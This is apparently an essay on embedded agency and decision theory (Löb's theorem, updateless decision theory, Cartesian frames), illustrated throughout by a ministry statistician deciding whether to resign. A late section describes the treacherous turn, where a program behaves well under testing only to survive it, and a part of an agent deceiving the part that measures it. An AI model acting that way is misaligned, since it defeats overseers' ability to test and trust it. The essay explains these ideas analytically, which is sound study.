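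The official resembles Emmy because her colleagues form opinions of her and act on them, a year in the job may change what she cares about, and her picture of the ministry leaves out most of it.

### Why the choice looks easy from outside

Readers can easily see what Emmy should do. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because whoever states a decision problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. After that separation, which is most of the difficulty, a theorist can try different agents in the same problem and see which does best.

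The same distinction applies to the exit game. An analyst can replace an official who has a fair job offer with one who has nowhere to go, and compare how the minister responds. The official can't make that substitution herself. She will either resign or stay, and she will see only what follows from that choice.

Judging an option gets harder when a forecast can affect what it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will read the map and then build the road somewhere else. No accurate map is possible, however much the mapmaker knows. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example with a single agent. A safe option pays ½ for certain. The other option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same problem, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew everything would know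 its own choice. If that choice were the safe option, the other would be worth 1 and the agent should switch, but after switching it would get nothing.

A ministry could create a similar situation by offering generous severance pay only to staff it is sure will stay. An official who knows she will stay then sees a large payment for leaving. But if the payment persuades her to leave, the ministry was wrong about her, and it would not have made the offer if it had predicted her choice correctly.

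### Five dollars or ten

The simplest way to calculate the value of an action is to ask how likely each result is, given that one takes it. If A is the official's resignation and B is the minister's change of mind, the probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If she is certain that she won't resign, P(A) and P(A and B) are both 0, so the answer is 0/0, which is undefined. She can't learn anything about resigning from this calculation, including whether it would be bad.

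A program that reasons by logical proof instead of probability can do worse, because it can reach a definite but absurd answer. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and wants only money. It knows its own code, and it knows the code of its surroundings, which pay out whichever bill it takes. It follows three instructions:

1. Spend some time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
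2. On finding a proof in which x is greater than y, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

If the program searches for long enough, it always takes the five, even though one would expect the search to fail and the program to take the ten. The explanation uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

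1. Suppose that P has a proof. The program will find it and, because 5 is more than 0, will take the five.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because the program does not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The program can establish this by reasoning about its own code.
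4. According to Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of P would imply the truth of P, then one can prove P. With □ standing for "it is provable that", this is □(□P → P) → □P.
5. So P does have a proof. The program finds it and takes the five.

Every step of the proof is valid, but its conclusion, that taking the ten would bring the program nothing, is true only because the program never takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious* proof. Giving the program more time to search doesn't help, because finding the proof requires a long search.

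They admit to cheating a little, since the program takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten only by default. A fairer program would accept any proof about what taking each bill leads to, and act on it. If it tried short proofs first, it would quickly find the obvious proof and take the ten. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer when the surroundings become more complicated. If the same payouts came from a machine that was hard to analyse, the spurious proof could be the shortest.

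Something similar may happen when people think about resigning, even though they don't choose jobs by searching for proofs. To work out what would happen if she resigned, the official would have to consider the press, her successor, the minister's nerves and her savings. It is much quicker for her to think "I'm not the sort of person who resigns", and that belief stays true as long as she acts on it.

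### When leaving looks like madness

Assuming that an agent is always slightly uncertain of its own behaviour is an obvious way to avoid the 0/0, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that the resulting calculation can still be unreasonable. They imagine an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. It therefore expects going right to be terrible and goes left, which is a mistake if this is its only reason for always going left.

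A member who has been loyal for a long time can make the same mistake. Suppose the official has spent fifteen years in the ministry and cannot picture herself resigning unless she has had a breakdown. She then imagines life after resigning as being ill, estranged from her friends and unable to work at the university. She concludes that resigning would be a disaster, but the problems she imagines are consequences of the breakdown.

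Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. She thinks a breakdown is a hundred times more likely to make her resign than a calm decision is. Resigning in a breakdown would be worth −50 to her, and resigning calmly would be worth 5. Given only that she resigns, the average is

(100 × −50 + 1 × 5) / 101,

or about −49. The only kind of resignation she can decide on is the calm one, worth 5, but it hardly affects the average because she is so sure that she will never choose it. If she then stays, her colleagues see a loyal official, and she has one more year of evidence that she doesn't resign.

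An absurd picture of the alternative does harm only when the alternative is the better choice. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone about to take ten dollars rather than five might think, "I'd have to be blind" to take the five. The thought is silly but harmless, because the five is the worse choice anyway. So the official can't tell from how mad resigning feels whether it is the worse choice.

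She might do better to take the theorist's position and ask what would happen if a sensible person with her job, savings and job offer thought it over for a month and then resigned. This lets her judge the resignation separately from the breakdown, but it also leaves out facts particular to her, some of which may matter, such as a real history of illness.

### Resigning at random

Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that occasionally tries each option instead of relying on imagination. In *epsilon-exploration*, the agent takes a random action with a small probability, epsilon, and learns from the result. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it may treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent this is to have the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

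Oesterheld and colleagues build a theory of rationality around a similar requirement. Their agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if the rewards on those tests fall well short of the predictions. The theory does not need to specify what reward an untried option would have produced. Under this theory, the official could not dismiss resignation forever if no one had tried it.

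The requirement applies to an agent that makes an endless series of decisions, but the official may resign only two or three times in her life and will rarely get her post back. She can try smaller versions of leaving, such as a secondment, or look at what happened to colleagues who left.

But even a successful trial can mislead, because an act can have different results once people expect it from the agent. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's code, and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if sure of getting away with it. An occasional random theft might pay well, because the interviewer could not have predicted it, or might not think a single lapse worth punishing. If the agent learned from this that stealing pays and began to steal regularly, the interviewer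 would see that it was untrustworthy and wouldn't hire it.

The same is true of resignations, though the guard's lesson runs in the opposite direction. Suppose an official who has never complained resigns without warning over the minister's plan to close the clinics. The minister had no reason to fear this when he made the plan, and he hears of it only after she has gone. He replaces her and closes the clinics. Her colleagues conclude that resigning achieves nothing, though they have only seen what a surprise resignation achieves. If the minister had known for years that his statisticians would leave over a plan like this one, he might never have drafted it.

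Surprise can also make resigning look more effective than it would be as a regular practice. A newspaper may give its front page to the first official in twenty years to resign on principle and ignore the sixth. A minister who knows that an official is ready to resign can keep her out of important meetings, train her successor early, or hire people with fewer scruples. So the official can't learn much from the results of past resignations about the value of being known as someone who would resign, and she can't assume that they understate it.

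### Colleagues who reason alike

So far, only the official has faced this kind of decision. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the twin version, the players are exact copies, with the same experiences and way of deciding, but they cannot communicate.

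*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it would cause. A player's choice has no effect on the twin in the other room, and defecting gets her 1 more than cooperating whatever the twin does. So both defect and get 1. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by how good it would be to learn that you had taken it. A player who learns that she has cooperated also learns that her twin has, so she will get 2. If she learns that she has defected, she can expect only 1. So both cooperate.

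Colleagues are not exact copies, and Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, work out what happens when players are unsure how alike they are. Each player uses evidential reasoning and cares only about the current round, but the game repeats. Each starts with a probability, α, that the other is a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's strategy is unrelated to its own. Cooperating then gains 1 if the other player is a copy and loses 1 if not, so it is worth doing when the probability of a copy is above one half. Players who start below one half defect at first. But every round in which they both do the same thing is evidence that they are copies, and they may eventually become confident enough to cooperate. They do so if

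α > m / (1 + m),

where m is the probability they give at the start to an unrelated player defecting for ever against someone who always defects. If m is 0.2, they need to start with α above one in six. If α is lower, they defect for ever, although they really are copies.

The ten statisticians who could together stop the minister's plan face a similar problem if they have to decide separately. Suppose each loses 1 by resigning and gains 3 if the minister gives way, and he will give way only if all ten resign. One of them thinks there is a probability c that the other nine will decide as she does, and that otherwise they will stay. On evidential reasoning, resigning is worth 3c − 1 to her, so she should resign if c is above one third. On causal reasoning, it matters whether her resignation would lead the others to resign. It won't if they all decide before they hear of it, so in that case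 she should stay.

The evidential argument works only if the statistician's colleagues would have decided differently had she done so. It isn't enough that they usually behave alike. If the other nine will stay whatever happens, they are very predictable, but her resigning is no evidence that they will resign. They would have to reason as she does from the same facts, and treat their own choices as evidence about everyone else's. Few people in a ministry think like that, so a statistician who does can probably treat her choice as evidence about only a few colleagues. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's control over others should fall sharply as they become less like it, but they don't know how to calculate the decline.

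People can also mistake evidence about the world for influence over it. Suppose officials tend to resign after hearing rumours that their department will close. A resignation is then evidence of closure, and a crude evidential reasoner might stay to avoid the bad news, even though staying wouldn't keep the department open. Defenders of evidential decision theory answer that she already knows whether she has heard a rumour, so her decision gives her no further evidence of closure. This answer works when she knows her own reasons, but people often don't.

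Even if the ten reasoned identically, resigning together might not be the best result. Suppose the ministry needed four of them to leave and six to stay and argue. If they all followed the same reasoning to a definite answer, they would all leave or all stay. They could do better if each left with a probability of 40 per cent, although the number who left would still vary.

In most offices, a member can ask her colleagues what they intend to do. Once they tell her and she believes them, her own choice is no longer evidence about theirs, and she faces the ordinary problem of organising them. She should therefore seldom choose as if she were deciding for all of them.

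### A policy of leaving

The official can choose a policy instead of a single act, and the minister may react to that policy before the official has acted on it. *what makes a theory of intelligence useful*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separates the theory of choosing the best action from the theory of choosing the best decision procedure when the environment can read that procedure.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with a card game. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability p that it is high. The scoring rewards him for stating his honest belief. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has, so she wants him to think it is low.

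Before seeing her card, Alice would want to commit to never showing it, because Bob understands how she thinks. If she shows every low card, he will say 0 when he sees one, and she will lose nothing. But he will also know that a hidden card is high and say 1, which will cost her a dollar. Her expected loss is then 50 cents, the average of nothing and a dollar. If she never shows a card, he always says ½, and she loses 25 cents every time. Once she sees that her card is low, showing it seems obviously right, because she would lose nothing instead of 25 cents.

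Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever would have seemed wisest before it learned its present situation. The updateless Alice hides her low card. This resembles McClennen's resolute choice, in which an agent carries out a plan she made earlier, but Alice follows the plan she would have committed herself to, even if she never made one.

An official who sometimes has a job offer is in a position like Alice's. In the exit game, a minister who values her at 1.5 yields if he thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that she would leave. Suppose she has an offer in seven years out of ten. If she never mentions offers, he will put the chance at 70 per cent and yield every year. If she mentions every offer, he will know when she doesn't have one and ignore her in those three years. So she does better by keeping quiet, although when she has an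 offer she'll be tempted to mention it to make sure he yields. If she had offers in only five years out of ten, he would put the chance at 50 per cent and never yield if she kept quiet, so she should show him every offer.

A policy of leaving if ignored can be valuable even when actually leaving is worse than staying. Once the minister has ignored the official with nowhere to go, the official gets −0.3 if she leaves and −0.2 if she stays. She should therefore stay by causal reasoning, and also by evidential reasoning, because she already knows that he has ignored her. But if the minister had been sure that she would leave if ignored, he would have yielded, and she would have got 0.8.

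Suppose he yields with probability t to an official who really would leave if ignored, and with probability u to one who would only say so. The policy of leaving is worth

0.8t − 0.3(1 − t) = 1.1t − 0.3,

and the policy of bluffing is worth

0.8u − 0.2(1 − u) = u − 0.2.

If t is 0.6 and u is 0.4, the policy of leaving is worth 0.36 and bluffing is worth 0.2. If the minister can't tell the two kinds of official apart, and both probabilities are 0.6, bluffing is worth 0.4, which is more than leaving. Being willing to leave at a loss therefore helps the official only if the minister can detect it. A minister who has worked with her for ten years might, but a new one probably couldn't. Staying silently is worth 0, so if t were below about 0.27, she would do better to do that than to adopt the policy of leaving.

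She is unlikely to discover the value of such a policy by trial and error. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied agents that learn how much reward each action brings when the results depend on their policy. Such an agent can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, roughly one where each action still looks best once the environment has responded to the policy. This need not be the best policy available. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some cases a learning agent normally cannot settle on one. If the official learned only from what happened after the minister ignored her, she would find that staying hurts slightly less than leaving and come to stay every time. The minister would learn that he could ignore her.

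"Newcomblike" refers to a puzzle named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take a closed box, or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a simple learning agent that takes only the closed box, which is the best strategy here. Where the agent has no grounds for assigning probabilities to its hypotheses, it chooses the policy with the best worst case. This might suit an official who has no idea how her minister will react, but it would suit her badly if her worst case for resigning were the imagined breakdown.

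### Tests, threats and surprises

If the minister can read the official's policy, he can also exploit it. Demski and Garrabrant note that a powerful predictor can control an agent by choosing which predictions to reveal. If the official tends to live up to expectations, the minister can get her to stay by telling her that he has always relied on her to do so. If she would do the opposite of whatever he predicted, he could not tell her an accurate prediction. Demski and Garrabrant answer that she chooses her pattern of responses and can choose one that benefits her. For instance, she could make the same decision whatever he says he expects.

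Threats are harder to deal with. The minister might say that he will close ten more clinics if the official resigns. If she is known to ignore such threats, he has less reason to make them. But he may misjudge her or test her reputation, and then she has to let the ten clinics close or abandon her policy. An updateless official would let them close, even though patients would suffer, because ignoring threats was the best policy across all the ministers she might have had.

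The minister can have a policy too, and he sees her policy of resigning as a threat. If he is known never to give way to resignations, and she is known always to resign when ignored, she leaves and gets −0.3, while he gets 1 instead of the 1.5 he would have got by yielding. Each would have gained if the other had adapted. Advising both to do what would have seemed wisest beforehand doesn't settle which of them should have committed first.

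Demski and Garrabrant's main objection to updateless theory is that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An embedded agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all the decisions. Before joining, the official could have decided what to do if the minister falsified figures or closed clinics, but not what to do about a scandal of a kind nobody had thought of. To work out what her earlier self would have wanted, she has to imagine that self knowing things it didn't know, and a year in the ministry may influence what she imagines.

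*Policy selection solves most problems*, a LessWrong post, suggests a partial remedy for artificial reasoners. An early stage of reasoning, which has done little calculation, chooses how the agent will use the conclusions of a later, better-informed stage instead of choosing the action itself. The official could likewise decide before joining whose advice she will take and how she will weigh new facts, without yet deciding whether to leave. According to the post, the method isn't guaranteed to provide the insight one would want from a real solution. The early stage also has to know enough to choose a sensible procedure.

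### Agents that predict themselves

Since Demski and Garrabrant's informal survey, researchers have tried to prove what happens when an agent like AIXI has to treat itself as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, observe that people had usually assumed, without proof, that the most direct version of such an agent would fail. Ordinary AIXI predicts only its observations, while this version, which they call joint AIXI, predicts a single sequence containing both its actions and its observations, as if the same laws produced both.

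They consider an extremely simple environment, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident of this rule. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls towards zero, whereas ordinary AIXI's predictor keeps that probability above a fixed positive level.

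This is a worst-case result. No computer could generate the sequence of actions that causes the failure, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose those actions itself. So they have not shown that joint AIXI fails when it picks its own actions, let alone that every agent that models itself fails to learn. The predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, and they also prove that if these are rescaled to add up to exactly 1, the predictor learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments with an element of chance, but leave the question open. Both theorems are about predicting what follows the actions an agent takes, so they don't solve the problem of the ten-dollar bill it never takes.

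Meulemans and colleagues deal with that problem more directly. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings, and learn from their own actions as well as from what they observe. To avoid 0/0, the agents must give every possible action some positive probability, a condition called a "grain of uncertainty". An agent meets this condition if its beliefs include one universe in which everything happens at random.

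This lets an agent calculate the value of an action it has never tried, but the answer may be wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any fixed set of policies without randomness, there are beliefs that make those policies look best and that experience never contradicts. For example, an agent may believe that departing from its habits would be catastrophic, and because it never departs from them, it never finds out whether that is true. They call this a "self-fulfilling trap" and suggest that embedded agents may be especially prone to it, because such an agent can treat the departure itself as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

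An official who believes that only failures leave the ministry may be in such a trap, since resigning would seem to prove that she had failed. The theorem applies equally to policies of leaving. Someone who is convinced that no institution ever changes, and so quits every job within a year, never stays long enough to see one change.

Exploring at random could free an agent from the trap. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) showed that ideal Bayesian agents, which update their beliefs and plan perfectly, may never come to act optimally in an unknown environment. Agents that use *Thompson sampling*, which pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true, do eventually reach an approximate equilibrium with one another. But Meulemans and colleagues warn that random exploration can be unsafe and may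 leave an agent unable to act further. An official who resigned to test a theory could face that risk.

They also argue that evidential theory suits embedded agents better than causal theory, since an agent's decision is part of the world and not an intervention from outside it. This is convincing for the twins, but the trap also depends on treating one's own actions as evidence. An official can reasonably treat her decision as evidence about what similar colleagues will do without treating it as evidence about whether she is a failure. Evidential theory doesn't supply that distinction, so it has to come from her prior beliefs.

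These are models of ideal reasoners that no computer could run. To predict one another consistently, the agents must all consult the same imaginary oracle, which answers questions about programs that use it. A minister and an official have no such oracle. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, discuss an agent that is uncertain of its own future strategy, and point out that people also make plans without knowing which strategy they will finally follow. The official who gives herself a 60 per cent chance of leaving if the news is bad is planning in this way. Meulemans and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how an agent can safely change its own goals or way of deciding while staying faithful to its earlier goals. The official faces a version of that problem if she expects the ministry to change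 her.

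## Where the line between member and system is drawn

Emmy finds it hard to judge her options partly because nothing in her world marks where she ends and the rest begins. People draw such lines in different places for different purposes. A journalist writes that the ministry has decided to close forty clinics, as if the ministry were one person. The official's friends, talking about the same events, discuss what she might do and treat the ministry as her surroundings.

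In *Cartesian Frames* (2021), Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild develop a mathematical way to compare such descriptions. They work out how an agent's possible actions change with the level of description, and how the actions of several agents combine when they work together. They discuss uses in decision theory and formal epistemology, so applying the theory to resignations goes beyond their paper.

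### One report and two signatures

A *Cartesian frame*, written C = (A, E, ·), consists of a set A of options open to an agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a rule that gives the outcome a · e when the agent takes option a and the environment is in state e. It is easiest to picture as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state. Game theorists use similar tables, but with payoffs in the cells instead of just outcomes.

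Suppose the ministry has a report on how many deaths the clinic closures would cause, and will release it only if the official and a colleague both sign. We can first treat the two of them as a single agent, the office. Nobody else affects the outcome, so the table needs only one column of outcomes.

| The office's options | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Both sign | Released |
| Only the official signs | Held back |
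| Only the colleague signs | Held back |
| Neither signs | Held back |

Now let the official be the agent and move the colleague into her environment.

| The official's options | Colleague signs | Colleague refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Released | Held back |
| Refuse | Held back | Held back |

An agent can *ensure* an outcome if at least one row contains only that outcome, and can *prevent* it if at least one row doesn't contain it. An agent that can do both *controls* whether it happens. The office controls whether the report comes out, but the official can ensure only that it doesn't. Her colleague's table is the same, so each of them has a veto.

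If the ministry changes the rule so that either signature is enough, the official's table becomes:

| The official's options | Colleague signs | Colleague refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Released | Released |
| Refuse | Released | Held back |

She can now get the report released by herself, but she can no longer prevent its release, so she still doesn't control the outcome. The office controls it under both rules, and the change affects only how that power is divided between the two people in the office.

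The ten statisticians could stop the minister's plan, but only by all resigning, so any one of them could make the threat fail by staying. They are in the same position as the two signatories under the first rule.

The official's table would be the same if the second signature belonged to the minister, so she can't tell from it whether the other signatory is on her side. The tables record only whether the report comes out. If the cells also recorded who had signed, the official would control something under both rules, because she decides whether her own name is on the report.

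That second point applies to George the chemist. A utilitarian's table for George would record how fast the weapons research goes and how his family fares. Williams would also want it to record who does the research. The mathematics works equally well for both tables, so it can't settle which one George should use.

### Parts and promises

In the theory, one agent can be a *subagent* of another in two main ways. An *additive subagent* faces the same environment as the original agent but has fewer options, like someone who has made a promise. If the official promises never to sign, she becomes an additive subagent of the official she was before. A *multiplicative subagent* is one member of a team, such as a player on a football team. The official is a multiplicative subagent of the office.

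Formally, the outcome in the additive case is f(y, z), where z is the state of the environment. The original agent can choose any y in a set Y, while the subagent can choose only from part of Y. In the multiplicative case, the outcome is f(x, y, z). The team chooses both x and y and faces only z, while the member chooses x and faces both y and z. In the official's case, x is her decision, y is her colleague's, and z is everything else that matters. If the minister can also block publication, the office's table has two columns and the official's has four, one for each combination of what her colleague and the minister might do. The office can then no longer ensure that the report comes out.

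*Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, one of the blog posts in which Garrabrant developed the theory, argues that a player in a team and a person who has made a promise are special cases of one concept. In both cases, the subagent plays a game whose outcome is what the larger agent does. When the official and her colleague play, the outcome is what the office does. Someone who has made a promise plays alone, and her choice determines which of her original options she takes.

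A subagent need not be weaker than the agent it belongs to. In Garrabrant's example, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide. The same structure could arise in the ministry.

| The minister's options | Official would close the clinics | Official would keep them open |
|---|---|---|
| Close the clinics | Closed | Closed |
| Keep them open | Open | Open |
| Let the official decide | Closed | Open |

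Together, the minister and the official can close the clinics or keep them open. The minister is a member of this pair, so he is a subagent of it. But if he promises not to delegate, he keeps only the first two rows of his table, and the columns no longer differ. His table is then in effect the same as the pair's, so the pair is also a subagent of the minister.

This makes the official dispensable here in a precise sense, because the minister alone can bring about anything the two of them can. In the signature example, neither can get the report released without the other. The official is inside the system in both cases, but she has a veto over the report and no power over the clinics unless the minister lends it to her.

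### Four ways to redraw the table

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild define four operations that turn one frame into another.

| Operation | What happens to the table | In the signature example |
|---|---|---|
| Committing | The agent gives up some rows | The official promises to sign |
| Assuming | One rules out some columns | The official takes it for granted that her colleague will sign |
| Externalising | Part of the agent's choice moves into the environment | The office's table becomes the official's |
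| Internalising | Part of the environment moves into the agent | The official's table becomes the office's |

A promise of loyalty is a commitment. If the report needs both signatures and the official promises to sign, she keeps only her first row and can't ensure anything. If her colleague believes her, he can cross out the column in which she refuses, so he goes from having a veto to controlling whether the report comes out. If either signature were enough, the same promise would mean his choice didn't matter. A minister gains in the same way from an official who promises never to refuse, leak or leave. An agent can never ensure more after giving up rows, or less after crossing out columns.

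From the ministry's side, hiring a statistician internalises her only to the extent that the ministry decides what she does. To that extent, someone who might have worked for the minister's critics becomes one of the ministry's own resources. If she might refuse to sign, she is still partly in the ministry's environment, whatever her contract says.

Resigning is harder to classify. If the official's table covers her whole career and "resign" is one of the rows, resigning just means choosing that row. From the ministry's side, it is externalising, because her decision moves from the things the ministry decides to the things it has to deal with. If a law requires her personal signature on the report even after she has left, her resignation removes the ministry's power to ensure release, while the outcomes in the table stay the same.

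Resigning usually changes which outcomes an official can bring about. The ministry gives her successor the right to sign, so her signature no longer counts. But she can take her figures to a newspaper, which may publish them without anyone's signature. The old table has no cell for newspaper publication, and none of the four operations can add one, because they only rearrange existing outcomes. An official who judges resignation by that table will see that she loses her veto, but not that she could get her figures published.

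She could try to start with a table that includes every newspaper, successor and court case, but she would have to think of them all in advance.

### What a member can control and observe

Garrabrant also defines what it means for an agent to *observe* a fact. An agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it has an option that gives the same result as the first when the fact is true and the same result as the second when it is false. In other words, the agent can make its choices depend on the fact in any way it likes.

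Suppose the official sees whether her colleague has signed before she decides, and let the cells record who signs.

| The official's options | Colleague signs | Colleague refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Both | Official only |
| Refuse | Colleague only | Neither |
| Sign only if the colleague did | Both | Neither |
| Sign only if the colleague didn't | Colleague only | Official only |

The table contains every possible way of reacting to the colleague, so the official can observe what he did. The information also gives her more control. With only the first two rows, she controls whether she signs, and with all four she also controls whether the two of them act alike. But if the report needs both signatures, no amount of information lets her ensure its release.

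Apart from degenerate cases, no agent can both observe and control the same fact. To observe whether she herself signs, the official would need an option of signing if she doesn't sign and refusing if she does, which is impossible. The official who is certain that she will stay gets 0/0 when she tries to work out the value of resigning, but in a frame she controls whether she stays, so she can't also treat it as a known fact. This avoids the difficulty without solving it, because Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild start by assuming that an agent can freely choose among its options, and don't explain how an agent that can predict itself manages to do so.

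A theorist who studies the ministry without affecting it has a table with a single row, so by these definitions she observes everything and controls nothing. If an agent includes everyone with any effect on the outcome, its table has a single column. It then controls everything, but it has nothing left to react to and so observes nothing.

The definition of control strangely implies that a person controls nothing if somebody else might stop them from acting. In one of Garrabrant's examples, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, but a meteor may hit the earth before the agent is born. Every row has the same outcome in the meteor's column. To control a fact, the agent would need one row where it is always true and another where it is always false. Two rows that share an outcome can't differ in this way, so the agent controls nothing, not even whether it carries an umbrella.

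For the official, the meteor might be the minister dismissing her on Monday, before the report reaches her desk. Adding that column to her table removes all her control, though she can still ensure weaker facts, such as "either the minister dismissed me first or my name is on the report". Her colleague's veto also removed all her control in the first version of her table, because if he refuses, the report stays in the drawer whatever she does.

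Whether the official controls the signing depends on when the minister acts. If he lets her choose and then dismisses her for refusing, her two options lead to different outcomes, so she still controls whether she signs, although refusing now carries a heavy penalty. To take that control away, he would have to remove her from the report before she decides.

Strict control is too demanding for everyday use. Because the minister might lose an election before Monday, the definition says he controls nothing, just like his most junior clerk. Garrabrant addresses this with an operation called assuming, which deletes the column where the meteor strikes and asks what the agent would control without it. An official can reasonably assume she won't be dismissed if something really prevents it, such as a law that protects government statisticians. Without such protection, she would be ignoring a risk.

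### What the tables leave out

A column for a colleague who refuses doesn't show how likely he is to refuse. Suppose he is 90 per cent likely to sign. If the report needs both signatures, the official's signature raises the chance of release from 0 to 90 per cent. If either signature is enough, it raises the chance from 90 to 100 per cent. So the official's signature makes nine times as much difference when it can't ensure release by itself as when it can. If the colleague were only 10 per cent likely to sign, it would make nine times as much difference when it could ensure release by itself.

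The cells also don't record how much anyone wants the report to come out. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild leave probability and utility (the numerical value an agent puts on each outcome) for later work. Their theory covers what agents could do, but the official can't use it to work out whether resigning would be worth it.

Because the theory has no utilities, it also cannot represent the main reason for threatening to resign, which is that the minister may yield if he knows the official will leave if ignored. That benefit depends on what he wants and what he expects her to do, and a frame contains neither. In a frame, "leave if ignored" is one of the official's rows, and giving up the others can only reduce what she can ensure.

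Time isn't built in either, though one can recover some of it by treating each row as a whole policy, each outcome as a whole history, and each past choice as part of the environment. After the official signs, she can react to having signed but can no longer control it, and the same is true if she resigns. This puts her choices in order but doesn't help her decide whether to leave this year or next.

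### The dissenter from the organisation's side

If the ministry is the agent, the official is one of its parts, and a part that wants something different from the rest may be a problem. Two of Demski and Garrabrant's topics under embedded agency concern this. They are mostly thinking of artificial agents, but they mention royal succession and the difficulty of setting up an organisation that will keep to its purpose.

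In *robust delegation*, an agent creates or appoints a successor that is more capable than itself. Each has all the power in one sense, since the first agent decides what the successor will be like and the successor is much more intelligent. A minister, for example, hires statisticians because they know things he doesn't, and if he could check all their work he wouldn't need them. He may also be unable to state exactly what he wants, yet he needs them to act on what they learn. If he asks an official for an affordable health service and she concludes that his plan will kill people, it isn't obvious that she has let him down. Demski and Garrabrant warn that any successor might be malicious, and add that "we don't even know what it means not to be."

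Setting a measurable target doesn't remove the problem. According to *Goodhart's law*, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Suppose short waiting lists usually go with good care, and the minister starts to reward managers for short lists. Some managers may stop adding patients. They would serve the minister worse than the official who objects, even though they would look more loyal.

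*Subsystem alignment* is the problem of preventing an agent's parts from working against the agent or one another. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple agent with one part that aims at accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to measure its own success. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may fool the first part instead of succeeding. A ministry has a similar problem if its statisticians count deaths and its policy staff's careers depend on the count. Once the policy staff can choose what counts as a death from the closures, they can make the plan look harmless on paper, and a statistician who protests is the part of the ministry that still works properly.

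A large organisation can't avoid this by giving every part the same aim as the whole. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that builds houses and needs a part to work on the stairs. It doesn't want this part to care only about stairs, but giving the part the full goal of building houses would create a second house-builder inside the first. Someone who runs rural clinics for twenty years may come to care only about clinics, like a part that cares only about stairs, and defend them even when ambulances would save more lives. The minister may suspect, perhaps rightly, that this has happened to the official.

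He has more reason to worry about members who hide their aims. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the *treacherous turn*, in which a program behaves well during testing only in order to survive it, then pursues other goals afterwards. An official who keeps quiet for fifteen years so that she can reform the ministry from the top is following the same strategy, though her reasons may be good.

Watching such a program may never show whether to trust it. Suppose a safe program prints 1 for ever, while an unsafe one prints 1 for a long time and then prints 0. To be certain from watching alone that a program of a given length is safe, an observer would have to wait as long as the slowest unsafe program of that length takes to print 0. As programs get longer, that wait grows faster than any function a computer could calculate. Leaders have more evidence about their staff, since they can talk to them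 and ask people who have known them for years. But a clean record is weak evidence about someone who had a reason to keep it clean. Henry VIII seems to have thought much the same about More's silence. An official who objects openly at least lets the minister know that she disagrees.

All this takes the goals of the whole as given. A machine's goals are perhaps whatever its designers intended, but a ministry's might be those of the minister, parliament or the patients. If we treat parliament as the agent, the minister becomes a part too, and he may be the one working against the whole. An official who seems to be changing the ministry's aims may be trying to restore the ones parliament gave it.

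### Boundaries and going home

A Cartesian frame can put the line between agent and environment almost anywhere, but some lines seem less arbitrary than others. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, uses *boundary* to mean something that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings and whose existence isn't entirely a matter of that system's judgement. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall and a national border.

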